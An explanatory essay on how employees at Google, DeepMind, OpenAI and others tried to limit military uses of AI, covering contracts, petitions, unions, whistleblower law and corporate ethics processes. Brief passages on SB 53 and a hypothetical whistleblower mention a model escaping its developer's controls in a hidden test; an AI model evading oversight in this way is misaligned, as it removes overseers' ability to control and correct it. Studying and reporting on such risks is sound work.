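Turner concedes that Google's ethics review can sometimes stop a project. The contest to build drone swarms was easy to review because its purpose was obvious, but a contract that allows use for any lawful purpose gives reviewers little to examine. Google told the Washington Examiner that it supports work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and vehicle fleet maintenance, and reviewers may have judged the deal by uses like these. If an analyst later uses the same model to choose targets, nobody has to submit a new proposal for review.

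Some DeepMind researchers told The Next Web that it was incoherent for Google to both leave the contest and sign the contract. The two decisions could be consistent if Google is willing to sell a general tool but not to build a weapon, a distinction many suppliers of trucks and computers make. That distinction fits Google's old ban on technologies whose "principal purpose" is to cause injury better than it fits the 2018 pledge, whose signatories also promised not to support the use of autonomous weapons.

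The withdrawal did nothing to calm staff at the time because Google kept it quiet. If Google had told them in February that an ethics review had led it to give up a place in a $100 million contest, they would have had some evidence that the reviews mattered. They could also have cited the decision as a precedent, and executives negotiating a much larger role for Gemini may not have wanted that.

### The letter and Google's answers

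Shortly before the deal, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to *Google’s Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*. They wrote that they wanted AI to benefit humanity, not to be used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways".

This demand was broader than the one in February's joint letter with OpenAI staff, which opposed two particular uses. Turner signed although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. The ban would have blocked harmless uses too, but staff could have checked it far more easily, because they would only have needed to know whether Google had signed a classified contract. Nobody at Google can easily check what analysts do with Gemini on a classified network.

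A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually reached around 1,000 signatures, about a quarter as many as the Maven letter. The researcher, who asked for anonymity, said many colleagues didn't know about the contract, or even the letter, because Google had not discussed either internally. The low number is therefore weak evidence that most staff approved.

*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract on 28 April. Google also told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue. According to the DeepMind researcher, the closest employees got to an answer was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, so they had to rely on the press to learn what Google had signed.

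Publicly, the spokesperson said that Google still held to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This closely follows the contract's wording, including its ambiguity about surveillance. The statement describes Google's position but doesn't answer the staff's question about what Google could prevent.

In an interview after Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025, Hassabis denied that he had compromised on the 2014 promise. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments because nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

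That test was in the 2018 principles, but it applied only to technologies with a general risk of harm. The weapons exclusion had no such exception, and Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the later principles that removed it. On his last day, Turner pointed out the contradiction in the DeepMind channel, where he says many colleagues expressed disappointment. He also argues that Google can't weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the model. Google could make a rough estimate from the likely mix of uses, but it is least likely to hear about the worst ones.

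In October, when the BBC asked about further resignations, Google replied that it has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns". Such channels may protect employees who complain, but they don't require anyone to respond. Turner had written to three chief executives, sent memos to the lawyers and submitted a detailed proposal to the people Hassabis named. If his account is right, he was able to raise his concerns freely but got no decision.

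### The people who left

Turner could no longer work after Google signed. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and left without another job. When he published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal.

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of the Android platform, considered his resignation "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026), *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Besides objecting to the Pentagon contract, he accused management of quietly abandoning its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy that AI uses, and wrote that "none of this is being debated or communicated within the company", according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. His notice period ran until 31 August, so Google had more than two months to replace him.

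Sofia Liguori, who had stopped work the day after the announcement, resigned in October. In her farewell letter, which Biddle quotes, she objected to more than Google's military contracts. She had once hoped AI would help decarbonise power grids and protect ecosystems, but no longer believed that the general-purpose systems Google was racing to build would do more good than harm. Turner says a better contract might have kept him at Google for a few more months, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied Liguori.

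Andreas Kirsch took longer to leave, staying for more than five months after the news broke. The morning after it broke, he wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at DeepMind and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. While still at DeepMind, he wrote an essay, "Trust is not Governance". Turner says Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion there, that Hassabis's place in decision-making had produced too little to rely on.

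When Kirsch resigned in October, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified uses, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). He also thought it was inadequate for developing superintelligence safely. Hassabis had accepted a place among the decision-makers partly to help decide such questions when they arose. The terms that reporters have seen contain no binding limits on the Pentagon's use of Gemini, whether or not he sought them.

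## What gives staff leverage and what takes it away

Google gave up its Project Maven contract after about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in 2018, but kept its Gemini contract with the Pentagon after about 1,000 signed a letter against classified work in 2026. The other cases don't fit the explanation that the later letter failed because it had too few signatures. The Israeli contracts have two rows in the table because Google and Microsoft responded so differently.

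| Case | What staff wanted | How many acted | What changed | Was another supplier ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google: Maven, 2018** | An end to the contract and a ban on "warfare technology" | About 4,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and published limits, but dropped them in 2025 | Yes: Amazon and Microsoft, later Palantir |
| **Google and Amazon: Nimbus, from 2021** | Withdrawal from the contract | More than 390 signed at first; Google fired about 50 | Nothing visible | Unclear; the contract forbids both companies to withhold service |
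| **Microsoft: Israeli military, 2024–26** | An end to all military ties | Unknown; Microsoft dismissed at least eight | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit | Yes: reportedly Amazon |
| **OpenAI and Anthropic: safety, 2024–26** | Freedom to warn the public; slower development | 13 signed a letter in 2024; more than 1,100 people across the industry signed a petition in 2026 | OpenAI let former staff criticise it; both companies kept building stronger models | Yes: each other, and further rivals |
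| **Anthropic: Pentagon, 2026** | Two red lines, which management already defended | No known petition to Anthropic's management | Anthropic kept the red lines and lost the customer | Yes: OpenAI, within a day |
| **OpenAI: Pentagon, 2026** | The same red lines; an outside review of the contract | Nearly 900 signed jointly with Google staff; one senior resignation | New wording on surveillance within days, none on weapons | Yes: xAI, later Google |
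| **Google: classified Gemini, 2026** | No classified work | About 1,000 signed; a few resigned | Nothing in the contract | Yes: OpenAI and xAI had already signed |

### Too many explanations for six cases

The number of staff who object does not reliably predict the result. The Maven signatories were about 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff. About the same share of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter against military access to its technology, with no visible result. OpenAI released its former staff from a gag clause after one researcher refused to sign it and one reporter published it.

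Seniority doesn't explain much either. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the Gemini letter, and Google's chief scientist had publicly backed Anthropic in court. The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team could not get the chips the company had promised them. Senior people may have more influence when they threaten to leave, but outsiders rarely learn whether they have.

Publicity has a better record. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that treats the Maven protest as a joint effort by staff and journalists, in which employees leaked information about the project and signed their letter after the press had reported it. Press reports also led OpenAI to change its exit agreements and Microsoft to cut off the Israeli unit. But Nimbus and the Gemini contract continued despite plenty of bad press. Microsoft could disable an account, while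 Google would have had to break a contract. Publicity seems to work best when it reveals something that a company can't defend under its own rules and can easily fix.

Staff leverage depended more on whether the company could easily get out of a deal, as Google could with Maven but not with Nimbus, than on whether staff objected before it was signed. Alex Turner and his colleagues at DeepMind began their campaign two months before the Gemini contract and didn't stop it, while the Maven protesters and OpenAI's critics won changes to agreements that already existed.

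Another supplier was available in nearly every case, so the availability of alternatives can't explain why some protests succeeded and others failed. It better explains why the customer's use often continued after a successful protest. It also gives executives an argument against refusing. Nolan points out that Google could use this argument in 2026 because several rivals had accepted the same terms.

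Google could also argue in 2026 that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic. Google had faced no such punishment for leaving Maven. But fear of the government doesn't always prevent a change, since OpenAI got its new surveillance wording three days after the blacklisting.

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. One, who had resigned over Maven, said companies want to move money into AI and think it may even replace engineers. This probably matters for most of Google's workforce, but it is a weaker explanation for DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries a great deal about losing researchers.

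Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Between Google's two Pentagon disputes, the number of signatures fell, the company closed many internal mailing lists, the industry laid off staff, competitors signed similar contracts and the government punished a company that refused. Any of these could have changed the result. The most useful comparison is between Google and Microsoft over Israel, because they faced similar protests over the same customer at about the same time. The clearest difference between the two cases was in the contracts, although the leak about Microsoft was also more specific.

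The selection of cases is also biased, because disputes that reach the press are often those in which management refused to listen. Quiet objections may work more often than the table suggests. Google's ethics review, for example, may have kept the company out of the Pentagon's drone contest without any public protest.

### Many signatures or a few people who are hard to replace

A petition puts pressure on a company indirectly. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that staff leverage had never been "very direct" and had worked by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project too much trouble to continue. A long list of names shows executives that some people may leave, gives reporters a story and makes recruits wonder whether to accept an offer.

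A petition's weakness is that signing takes much less sacrifice than resigning. Of the roughly 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter, about a dozen resigned. Executives who expect a similarly small share to resign next time can wait for the anger to pass.

Turner therefore concentrated on a few people whom Google would struggle to replace, especially Jeff Dean. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who also attributes AI workers' power to the shortage of their skills and says their shared culture helps them act together.

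The Gemini dispute didn't settle whether Turner's theory is right, because nobody has shown that Dean threatened to resign over the contract. Turner's method wasn't properly tested unless he did, in which case Google accepted the risk of losing him.

The "Group of Nine" at Google fit neither theory well. They were few and fairly easy to replace, but they still got a security feature for military customers postponed. The two methods probably work better together, because a company finds it harder to replace or punish a few people who refuse when thousands of their colleagues are watching.

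### How a coalition comes apart

People who are hard to replace have even more power if they threaten to leave together. But each has to believe the others will go.

Suppose five researchers are considering a walkout over a contract. If at least four leave, the company will cancel the contract and take them all back. If three or fewer leave, it will keep the contract and those who left will lose their jobs. Each researcher values ending the contract at 100 points and losing her job at minus 60.

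One of them, Maya, is deciding whether to leave. Her choice affects the contract only if exactly three of her four colleagues leave. If all four leave, the company gives in whatever she does. If two or fewer leave and she joins them, she loses her job without affecting the contract.

| What Maya believes | Chance that she makes the difference | Chance that she loses her job for nothing | Gain from leaving rather than staying |
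|---|---|---|---|
| Each colleague is 70% likely to leave | 41% | 35% | +20 |
| Each colleague is 50% likely to leave | 25% | 69% | −16 |
| One colleague has taken a bonus to stay; each of the others is 70% likely to leave | 34% | 66% | −5 |

In the top row, she gains 41 per cent of 100 points by leaving and loses 35 per cent of 60, a net gain of 20. If her estimate of each colleague's chance of walking out drops to 50 per cent, she does better by staying. She dislikes the contract as much as before, and all five would win if they walked out together, but she no longer trusts the others enough to risk leaving.

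In the last row, the company gives one researcher a bonus, so the threat works only if all the others leave. Maya's opinion of her remaining colleagues hasn't changed, but she now expects to lose by leaving. Her colleagues can make the same calculation, so one bonus may keep all five. Even a false rumour about a bonus could have this effect.

Turner avoided this problem by relying on one person, but his plan depended on what that person was willing to do. Organisers could instead collect resignation letters and hand them in only when enough people have signed. That way Maya wouldn't have to leave alone, though the company could still pay people not to sign.

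A job offer from elsewhere can also hold a coalition together. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. With such an offer, Maya would lose almost nothing if she lost her job, instead of 60 points, so she could leave without worrying much about what her colleagues did. OpenAI's employees also had a financial motive, because Altman's removal had endangered a planned sale of their shares. An engineer who objects to a military contract usually has no such motive, and if her employer's rivals have signed similar contracts, moving to one of them won't solve her problem.

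### What studies of engineers have found

Most engineers with ethical objections never appear in a newspaper. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common subject was military uses, mentioned by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

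What engineers could achieve depended heavily on how much of the business they questioned. One engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes, and the company investigated and found a mistake in the data. When the same engineer objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would have denied some people insurance, the client didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An employee of a payday lender thought raising his concern was pointless because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

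The AI cases follow the same pattern: Google could drop Maven far more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic could stop building more powerful models.

Some engineers changed a product. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not release a rushed update that might harm patients, and management reconsidered. A researcher steered a project away from identifying faces by arguing that the team had too few people to do it. His real concerns were surveillance and bias, but he chose an argument that suited the company's interests. Others left and learned that the company had replaced them, though a few projects seem to have collapsed because only the person who left could do the work.

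Whether staff felt able to object often depended on their money and immigration status. One interviewee had an inheritance to live on. Another explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't find another quickly. The interviews took place before the large technology layoffs that began in late 2022, so even a good job market had not made these people feel secure. Only one of the 21 interviewees brought up union organising, and he had tried it alone.

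Widder and colleagues recruited people who chose to talk about their concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. A larger survey of 421 developers, by researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives some idea. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for surveilling citizens.

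People may act differently when they face a real assignment. But if the figure is roughly right, a manager who asks two randomly chosen developers has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one who will build the feature. One person's refusal is therefore a weak threat unless the work needs rare skills or staff refuse together.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) finds that AI developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role. However, they lack a strong community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their convictions.

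In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of protests over AI. They divide the handling of a harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and carrying out the response. Workers claim a part in this process because a system affects them, because they helped to make it, or because they have close knowledge of it. In the Pentagon disputes, staff mostly relied on having made the model. They could rarely claim close knowledge of how it was used, because the customer kept it secret. They could also identify a possible harm and still have no part in deciding what to do about it.

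### Reporting a danger and refusing a task

American labour law gives engineers some protection, but mainly when they protest about their own jobs. The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that this protection can cover political causes that affect people as employees. But in 1953 it had let a television station fire technicians who handed out leaflets attacking its programmes, because the leaflets didn't mention the technicians' dispute with the station over a new contract.

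An engineer who signs a letter saying that the Pentagon will use Gemini to watch Americans is in much the same position as those technicians. She would have a stronger claim to protection if the letter asked for a right to refuse such assignments, because that concerns her own working conditions. Employees who occupy company premises can lose protection even if their cause qualifies for it. The Act also excludes supervisors, so a director who manages a large team may have more influence than her engineers but less legal protection.

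Whistleblower laws are more useful to someone who discovers a danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents at the largest AI developers. They can report a breach of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The biggest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

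SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little help to an engineer who thinks a lawful Pentagon programme is dangerous.

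The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. They can report inside the company or to the authorities, and in some circumstances to the public. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. It would protect staff who report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also prevent companies from making employees sign these rights away. The bill is not yet law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

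These measures give little protection to a person who simply refuses lawful work. Suppose Ana and Ben work in California on a model that the military uses. Ana, who assesses safety risks, learns that the company has hidden a test in which the model escaped its controls, and she reports this to the attorney general. SB 53 may protect her from dismissal. Ben refuses a lawful instruction from his manager to relax a filter so that analysts can rank targets. The company can generally dismiss him for not doing his job.

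California protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, but an engineer who objects to something legal can't rely on this protection. An "any lawful use" contract may satisfy the company's lawyers and still leave her with only the choices Hirschman described, speaking up or leaving.

### The union at DeepMind

A union could try to negotiate a contract that gives staff the right to refuse work where the law doesn't. Such a right would have a precedent, since one engineer told Widder and colleagues that his company let anyone opt out of projects with a military use.

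In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office sought recognition for their union and another, Unite. If they succeed, theirs would be the first recognised union at a leading AI laboratory. Nolan explains that only the CWU's members at DeepMind took part in the 98 per cent vote to unionise, so it is little evidence of what their other colleagues think. Some headlines, such as The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, gave the impression that 98 per cent of all DeepMind's UK workers had voted to unionise.

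The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. An employee writing in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine* also asked for assurances about redundancies caused by automation. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on important products such as Gemini.

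Google refused voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the declined request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

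That choice of words matters because British law obliges an employer to bargain only on those three subjects with a union recognized through the legal process, unless the two sides agree to more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind now argues staff can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. If DeepMind is right, the union could win its ballot without gaining any right to bargain over work for the Pentagon.

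A strike would put more pressure on Google, but British law protects strikes over matters such as pay, working conditions and duties, so a strike simply to end the Gemini contract might not be protected. The union could more easily argue that the right to refuse a task is a condition of employment, so that right may be its most practical demand. It would spare individual engineers from military projects but wouldn't stop Google from giving the work to someone else.

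By 1 December, staff expected a ballot soon. The unit had grown to about 1,200 people, and the union needed more votes for recognition than against. Its organisers hoped over half the office would take part, which would give them a much stronger mandate than the members' vote in May. Steinhorn relies mainly on organisers and on Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, so the account may be optimistic about the union's chances.

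The organisers believe their leverage may not last, and told Steinhorn they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. Liguori thinks AI companies couldn't withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance. That is plausible now, but becomes less plausible as the models do more of the maintenance themselves.

Organisers are also gaining easier access to Google's British staff. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit there after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Unions have a weaker base among American technology workers. Steinhorn cites official figures that put union membership in computing and mathematical jobs at 3.7 per cent.

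### Contracts that silence former staff

Employees who leave can tell the public what their former colleagues can't, unless their contracts prevent it. Liguori's contract with DeepMind barred her for life from disparaging the company. She told Breese in *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026) that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different".

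After two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October, British colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same lifetime gag clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some protested that it could also silence warnings about AI risks. Google said it would drop the restriction for new employees, but that did not help people already bound by it who had something to disclose.

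That same week, a Google executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reported. By December the company was looking into amending existing contracts as well. That would be a real improvement, because a promise not to enforce the clause leaves it in the contract, and a former employee may not want to risk her savings on a future manager keeping that promise.

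British law already overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected disclosure, such as one about a crime or a danger to someone's health. But it may not protect a former engineer who says that Google shouldn't sell AI to armies, because that is an opinion about lawful business. So the clause most threatened the kind of criticism that Liguori wanted to make.

Google backed down within about three weeks of her resignation, much as OpenAI had over its exit agreements in 2024. Both companies could change their employment contracts without a customer's permission and without giving up any sales.

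## Methods that calm staff without changing the use

A supplier can change its own employment contracts much more easily than it can change what a customer does with a model, so a company whose staff are protesting will look for something it can do alone. It can publish principles or appoint a committee within weeks without changing the customer's contract. Sociologists have studied such measures since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and personnel departments.

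### Rules kept apart from the work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organisations have so many rules and offices that hardly affect their work. They argued that society comes to expect certain departments and procedures in any respectable organisation, and that an organisation without them looks negligent. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent, whether or not anyone enforces them. It may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, because they reassure investors and help managers show after a failure that they planned prudently. An organisation that leaves out the expected parts risks losing outside support, and its "internal dissidents are strengthened".

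The procedures an organisation is expected to follow often get in the way of its work, so it keeps the two apart. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. An organisation can do this by stating its goals vaguely and leaving difficult work to professionals whom managers don't supervise closely. It can also avoid collecting figures on results, as in Meyer and Rowan's example of hospitals that treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Inspections become rare or ceremonial, because a serious one might show that the work doesn't follow the procedures. Instead, people assume that everyone else is doing their job properly and overlook oddities.

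Much of this applies to companies that sell AI to armed forces. The public expects them to have AI principles and a review process, and Google has both. But its Pentagon contract refers vaguely to "appropriate human oversight", and nobody publishes figures on forbidden uses. When a departing researcher complained that Google knew little about how the Pentagon used its AI, the company replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process, without addressing what it knew about the use.

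The theory fits less well in other respects. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools, and less where customers can inspect a product. AI companies are in both positions, because their engineers constantly test models and customers compare them, but hardly anyone outside can measure how carefully a company chooses its military work. A method that depends on nobody looking closely is also unlikely to work well on staff who measure things for a living.

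The supplier doesn't create all of the gap. On a classified network, the customer's security rules can stop the supplier from inspecting even when it wants to. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it.

### When an office counts as obeying the law

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a case in which such measures changed what the law demanded. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work, and employers responded with anti-harassment policies, complaints procedures and training. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin describes "an army of experts", including personnel managers, consultants, insurers and judges, who helped develop and justify these measures.

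*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that people came to treat the policies and procedures as evidence of compliance, first inside companies and eventually in court. Lawyers and judges tended to infer that an employer did not discriminate merely because it had them. So if a woman sued because her manager kept passing her over for promotion, the company's complaints office might count in its favour, even if the office had never helped anyone. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is supposed to control help determine what it means.

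*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies her theory to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that encourage it: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and legal intermediaries, such as the lawyers and compliance staff who interpret the rules for a company. Military AI meets all three. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment, the results are mostly secret, and lawyers for the two sides work out in private what a contract means.

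The last step of Edelman's theory, in which judges defer to a company's own procedures, is mostly absent from disputes over AI sales and releases. The employers Edelman studied faced a statute that workers could sue under, whereas an engineer who thinks a contract breaks her company's AI principles generally cannot sue. When Anthropic's dispute reached the courts, the judges who upheld its blacklisting deferred to the president and the Secretary of War, not to a company's procedures. The theory better explains what happens inside a company, where colleagues can come to treat the existence of a review as evidence of a good result. It may apply more fully if regulators begin to accept AI companies' published safety procedures as proof that their models are safe.

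### What each method does to objectors

Companies in the six cases used, or could have used, nine methods that can quieten objectors without changing how the customer uses the AI. A method may deprive objectors of information or of an occasion to act, divide them, or give them a reason to wait. Many methods do more than one of these, so the table gives each method's main effect.

| Method | Example | Main effect on objectors |
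|---|---|---|
| **Restating existing law as if it were a new limit** | OpenAI's contract language on autonomous weapons | Removes the occasion to act, because the company seems to have met the demand |
| **Principles without bans** | Google's three tenets of 2025 | Removes the occasion to act, because no contract clearly breaks them |
| **Review bodies that only advise** | The outside ethics council that Google announced and dissolved in 2019 | Gives them a reason to wait for the advice |
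| **Filters that cannot see the relevant fact** | The classifier that Palantir reportedly offered Anthropic, if it read only text | Removes information, because misuse raises no special alarm |
| **Staff near the customer without power to stop it** | OpenAI's engineers with security clearances, on the published terms | Divides those who know from those who don't |
| **Private assurances that no deal will be signed** | Google's managers in March 2026, by Alex Turner's account | Gives them a reason to wait until it is too late |
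| **Silence about signature** | Google's classified Gemini contract | Removes information |
| **Narrower channels for discussion** | The mailing lists Google closed after Maven, by a former employee's account | Divides them, because they can't find one another |
| **Dismissal** | Google's firings after the Nimbus sit-ins | Divides them by removing organisers and frightening others |

A protest usually needs an event to organise around. If a company has promised not to build weapons, a weapons contract is such an event, because any engineer can compare the contract with the promise. It is hard to imagine a contract that clearly breaks a vaguer commitment, such as one to "bold innovation". Presenting existing law as a commitment also makes protest harder to organise, because the wording looks like what staff asked for. Anyone who keeps objecting has to explain why a promise not to break existing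 rules adds so little, and colleagues may lose interest before the explanation is finished. OpenAI's staff got this argument across on surveillance, but not on weapons.

Waiting weakens the staff's position when a deal is hard to leave. Suppose 600 engineers threaten in March to stop work if their company signs a contract. Managers promise that an advisory panel will report in June. A walkout before June would look unreasonable, so the engineers keep working, and the company signs in April. By June they are asking it to break an agreement. The delay would matter little if the company could let the contract lapse, as Google did with Maven, but it would matter a lot under terms like those of Nimbus. A private assurance can cause the same delay without a panel, and it leaves the staff with nothing in writing.

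A promise of reform also has a drawback for the company. Meyer and Rowan observed that an organisation that promises proper arrangements for the future makes its present ones look illegitimate. When Google's cloud chief promised AI principles in 2018, she also said she was sorry that the company had signed the Maven contract without them, an admission that staff could use against the contract.

A filter that can't distinguish forbidden requests from permitted ones gives staff no more evidence about misuse than saying nothing would, but it may be more persuasive because it seems to provide evidence. An engineer who hears that such a filter has found nothing unusual in six months may conclude that nobody is misusing the model, but she would have heard the same report if someone were.

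Closing a mailing list makes it harder for staff to find out who shares their opinion of a contract, though it doesn't change that opinion. In the example of five researchers considering a walkout, Maya decided to stay when she thought each colleague was 50 per cent likely to leave instead of 70. A company can lower her estimate by closing the places where her colleagues would have told her their plans. Security clearances can also divide staff. The engineers who learn most about the customer's work can't discuss it, while their colleagues may be reassured that someone they trust is involved.

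Unlike the other methods, dismissal can silence staff without calming them. Those who remain may protest less but think worse of the company. Dismissal can also provoke new objections, as it did in October 2026 when the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed published their letter.

### The customer's part

The customer also has an interest in keeping a supplier's staff quiet, because it can lose its supplier if they protest. After Maven, some Pentagon officials worried about relying on Google again. A buyer can reduce that risk by accepting wording that doesn't limit how it uses the AI.

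Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that in the last week of talks before the blacklisting, the Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy. According to an unnamed person familiar with the talks, Anthropic thought the terms did too little to stop the Pentagon from setting the limits aside when it thought this necessary. The Pentagon may have wanted room for a real emergency. But a buyer that can decide for itself when a limit applies loses little by agreeing to a strict one, and the supplier's executives can then show their staff the strict wording in the contract.

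A buyer can also offer to consult its suppliers, for example through a standing group of engineers and officers. Such a group might discuss only where the technology is suitable, which is the advice Sam Altman said the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. An engineer who objects to an operation itself could then join the group and find that her objection is outside its remit.

The third possibility is to buy through a contractor that reassures the supplier's staff. The Decoder quotes Dario Amodei's view that Palantir regarded placating unhappy employees as "the service we provide". Whether or not he was right, this arrangement could suit a buyer, because the contractor would run the filter and answer the supplier's questions, and the buyer would not have to promise the supplier's engineers anything.

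A customer can also discourage suppliers from discussing limits in public. Fortune reports that at OpenAI's staff meeting on 27 February, one of the company's national security officials blamed Amodei for the breakdown between Anthropic and the government. The official said Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly by publishing blog posts. An executive who hears this has reason to negotiate quietly even if he means to hold firm, and his staff then can't tell whether he is resisting or giving in.

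### What ethics teams can stop

Some technology companies employ people to raise ethical problems from inside. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork in the industry and interviewed 17 people who had taken on this work, most of them in formal roles, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. They called these people "ethics owners" because companies call the person responsible for a project its owner.

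Three common industry beliefs limited what the ethics owners could do: that talented engineers are the best judges of ethical questions, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market decides what a company can afford. Companies therefore favoured checklists, training and software tools, which fitted easily into existing work. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

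Following a procedure can make people less alert to risk. Metcalf and colleagues compare the technology industry with NASA before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when a space shuttle broke apart and its crew died. NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures conscientiously but gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. Similarly, a company that reviewed each small extension of a military contract separately could end up approving a use it would have refused at the start.

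The study also found that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so others in the industry learn mainly from scandals. Google's silence about leaving the Pentagon's drone contest fits this pattern.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how this work succeeds or fails. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observing talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics workers, but the workers had no authority to require a change before a launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a product launch.

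Managers also wanted numbers that were hard to produce. An intern called James had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity on its platform unchecked than by slowing that activity down, and he never saw any. Frequent reorganisations made ethics workers' jobs harder because they depended on personal relationships, and James had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

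Ethics workers sometimes won real changes with these tactics, so Ali and colleagues rejected "ethics washing" as too simple a description. But their success depended on who happened to be on the product team, and they took personal risks. One left his company because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may well have missed some of the worst conflicts.

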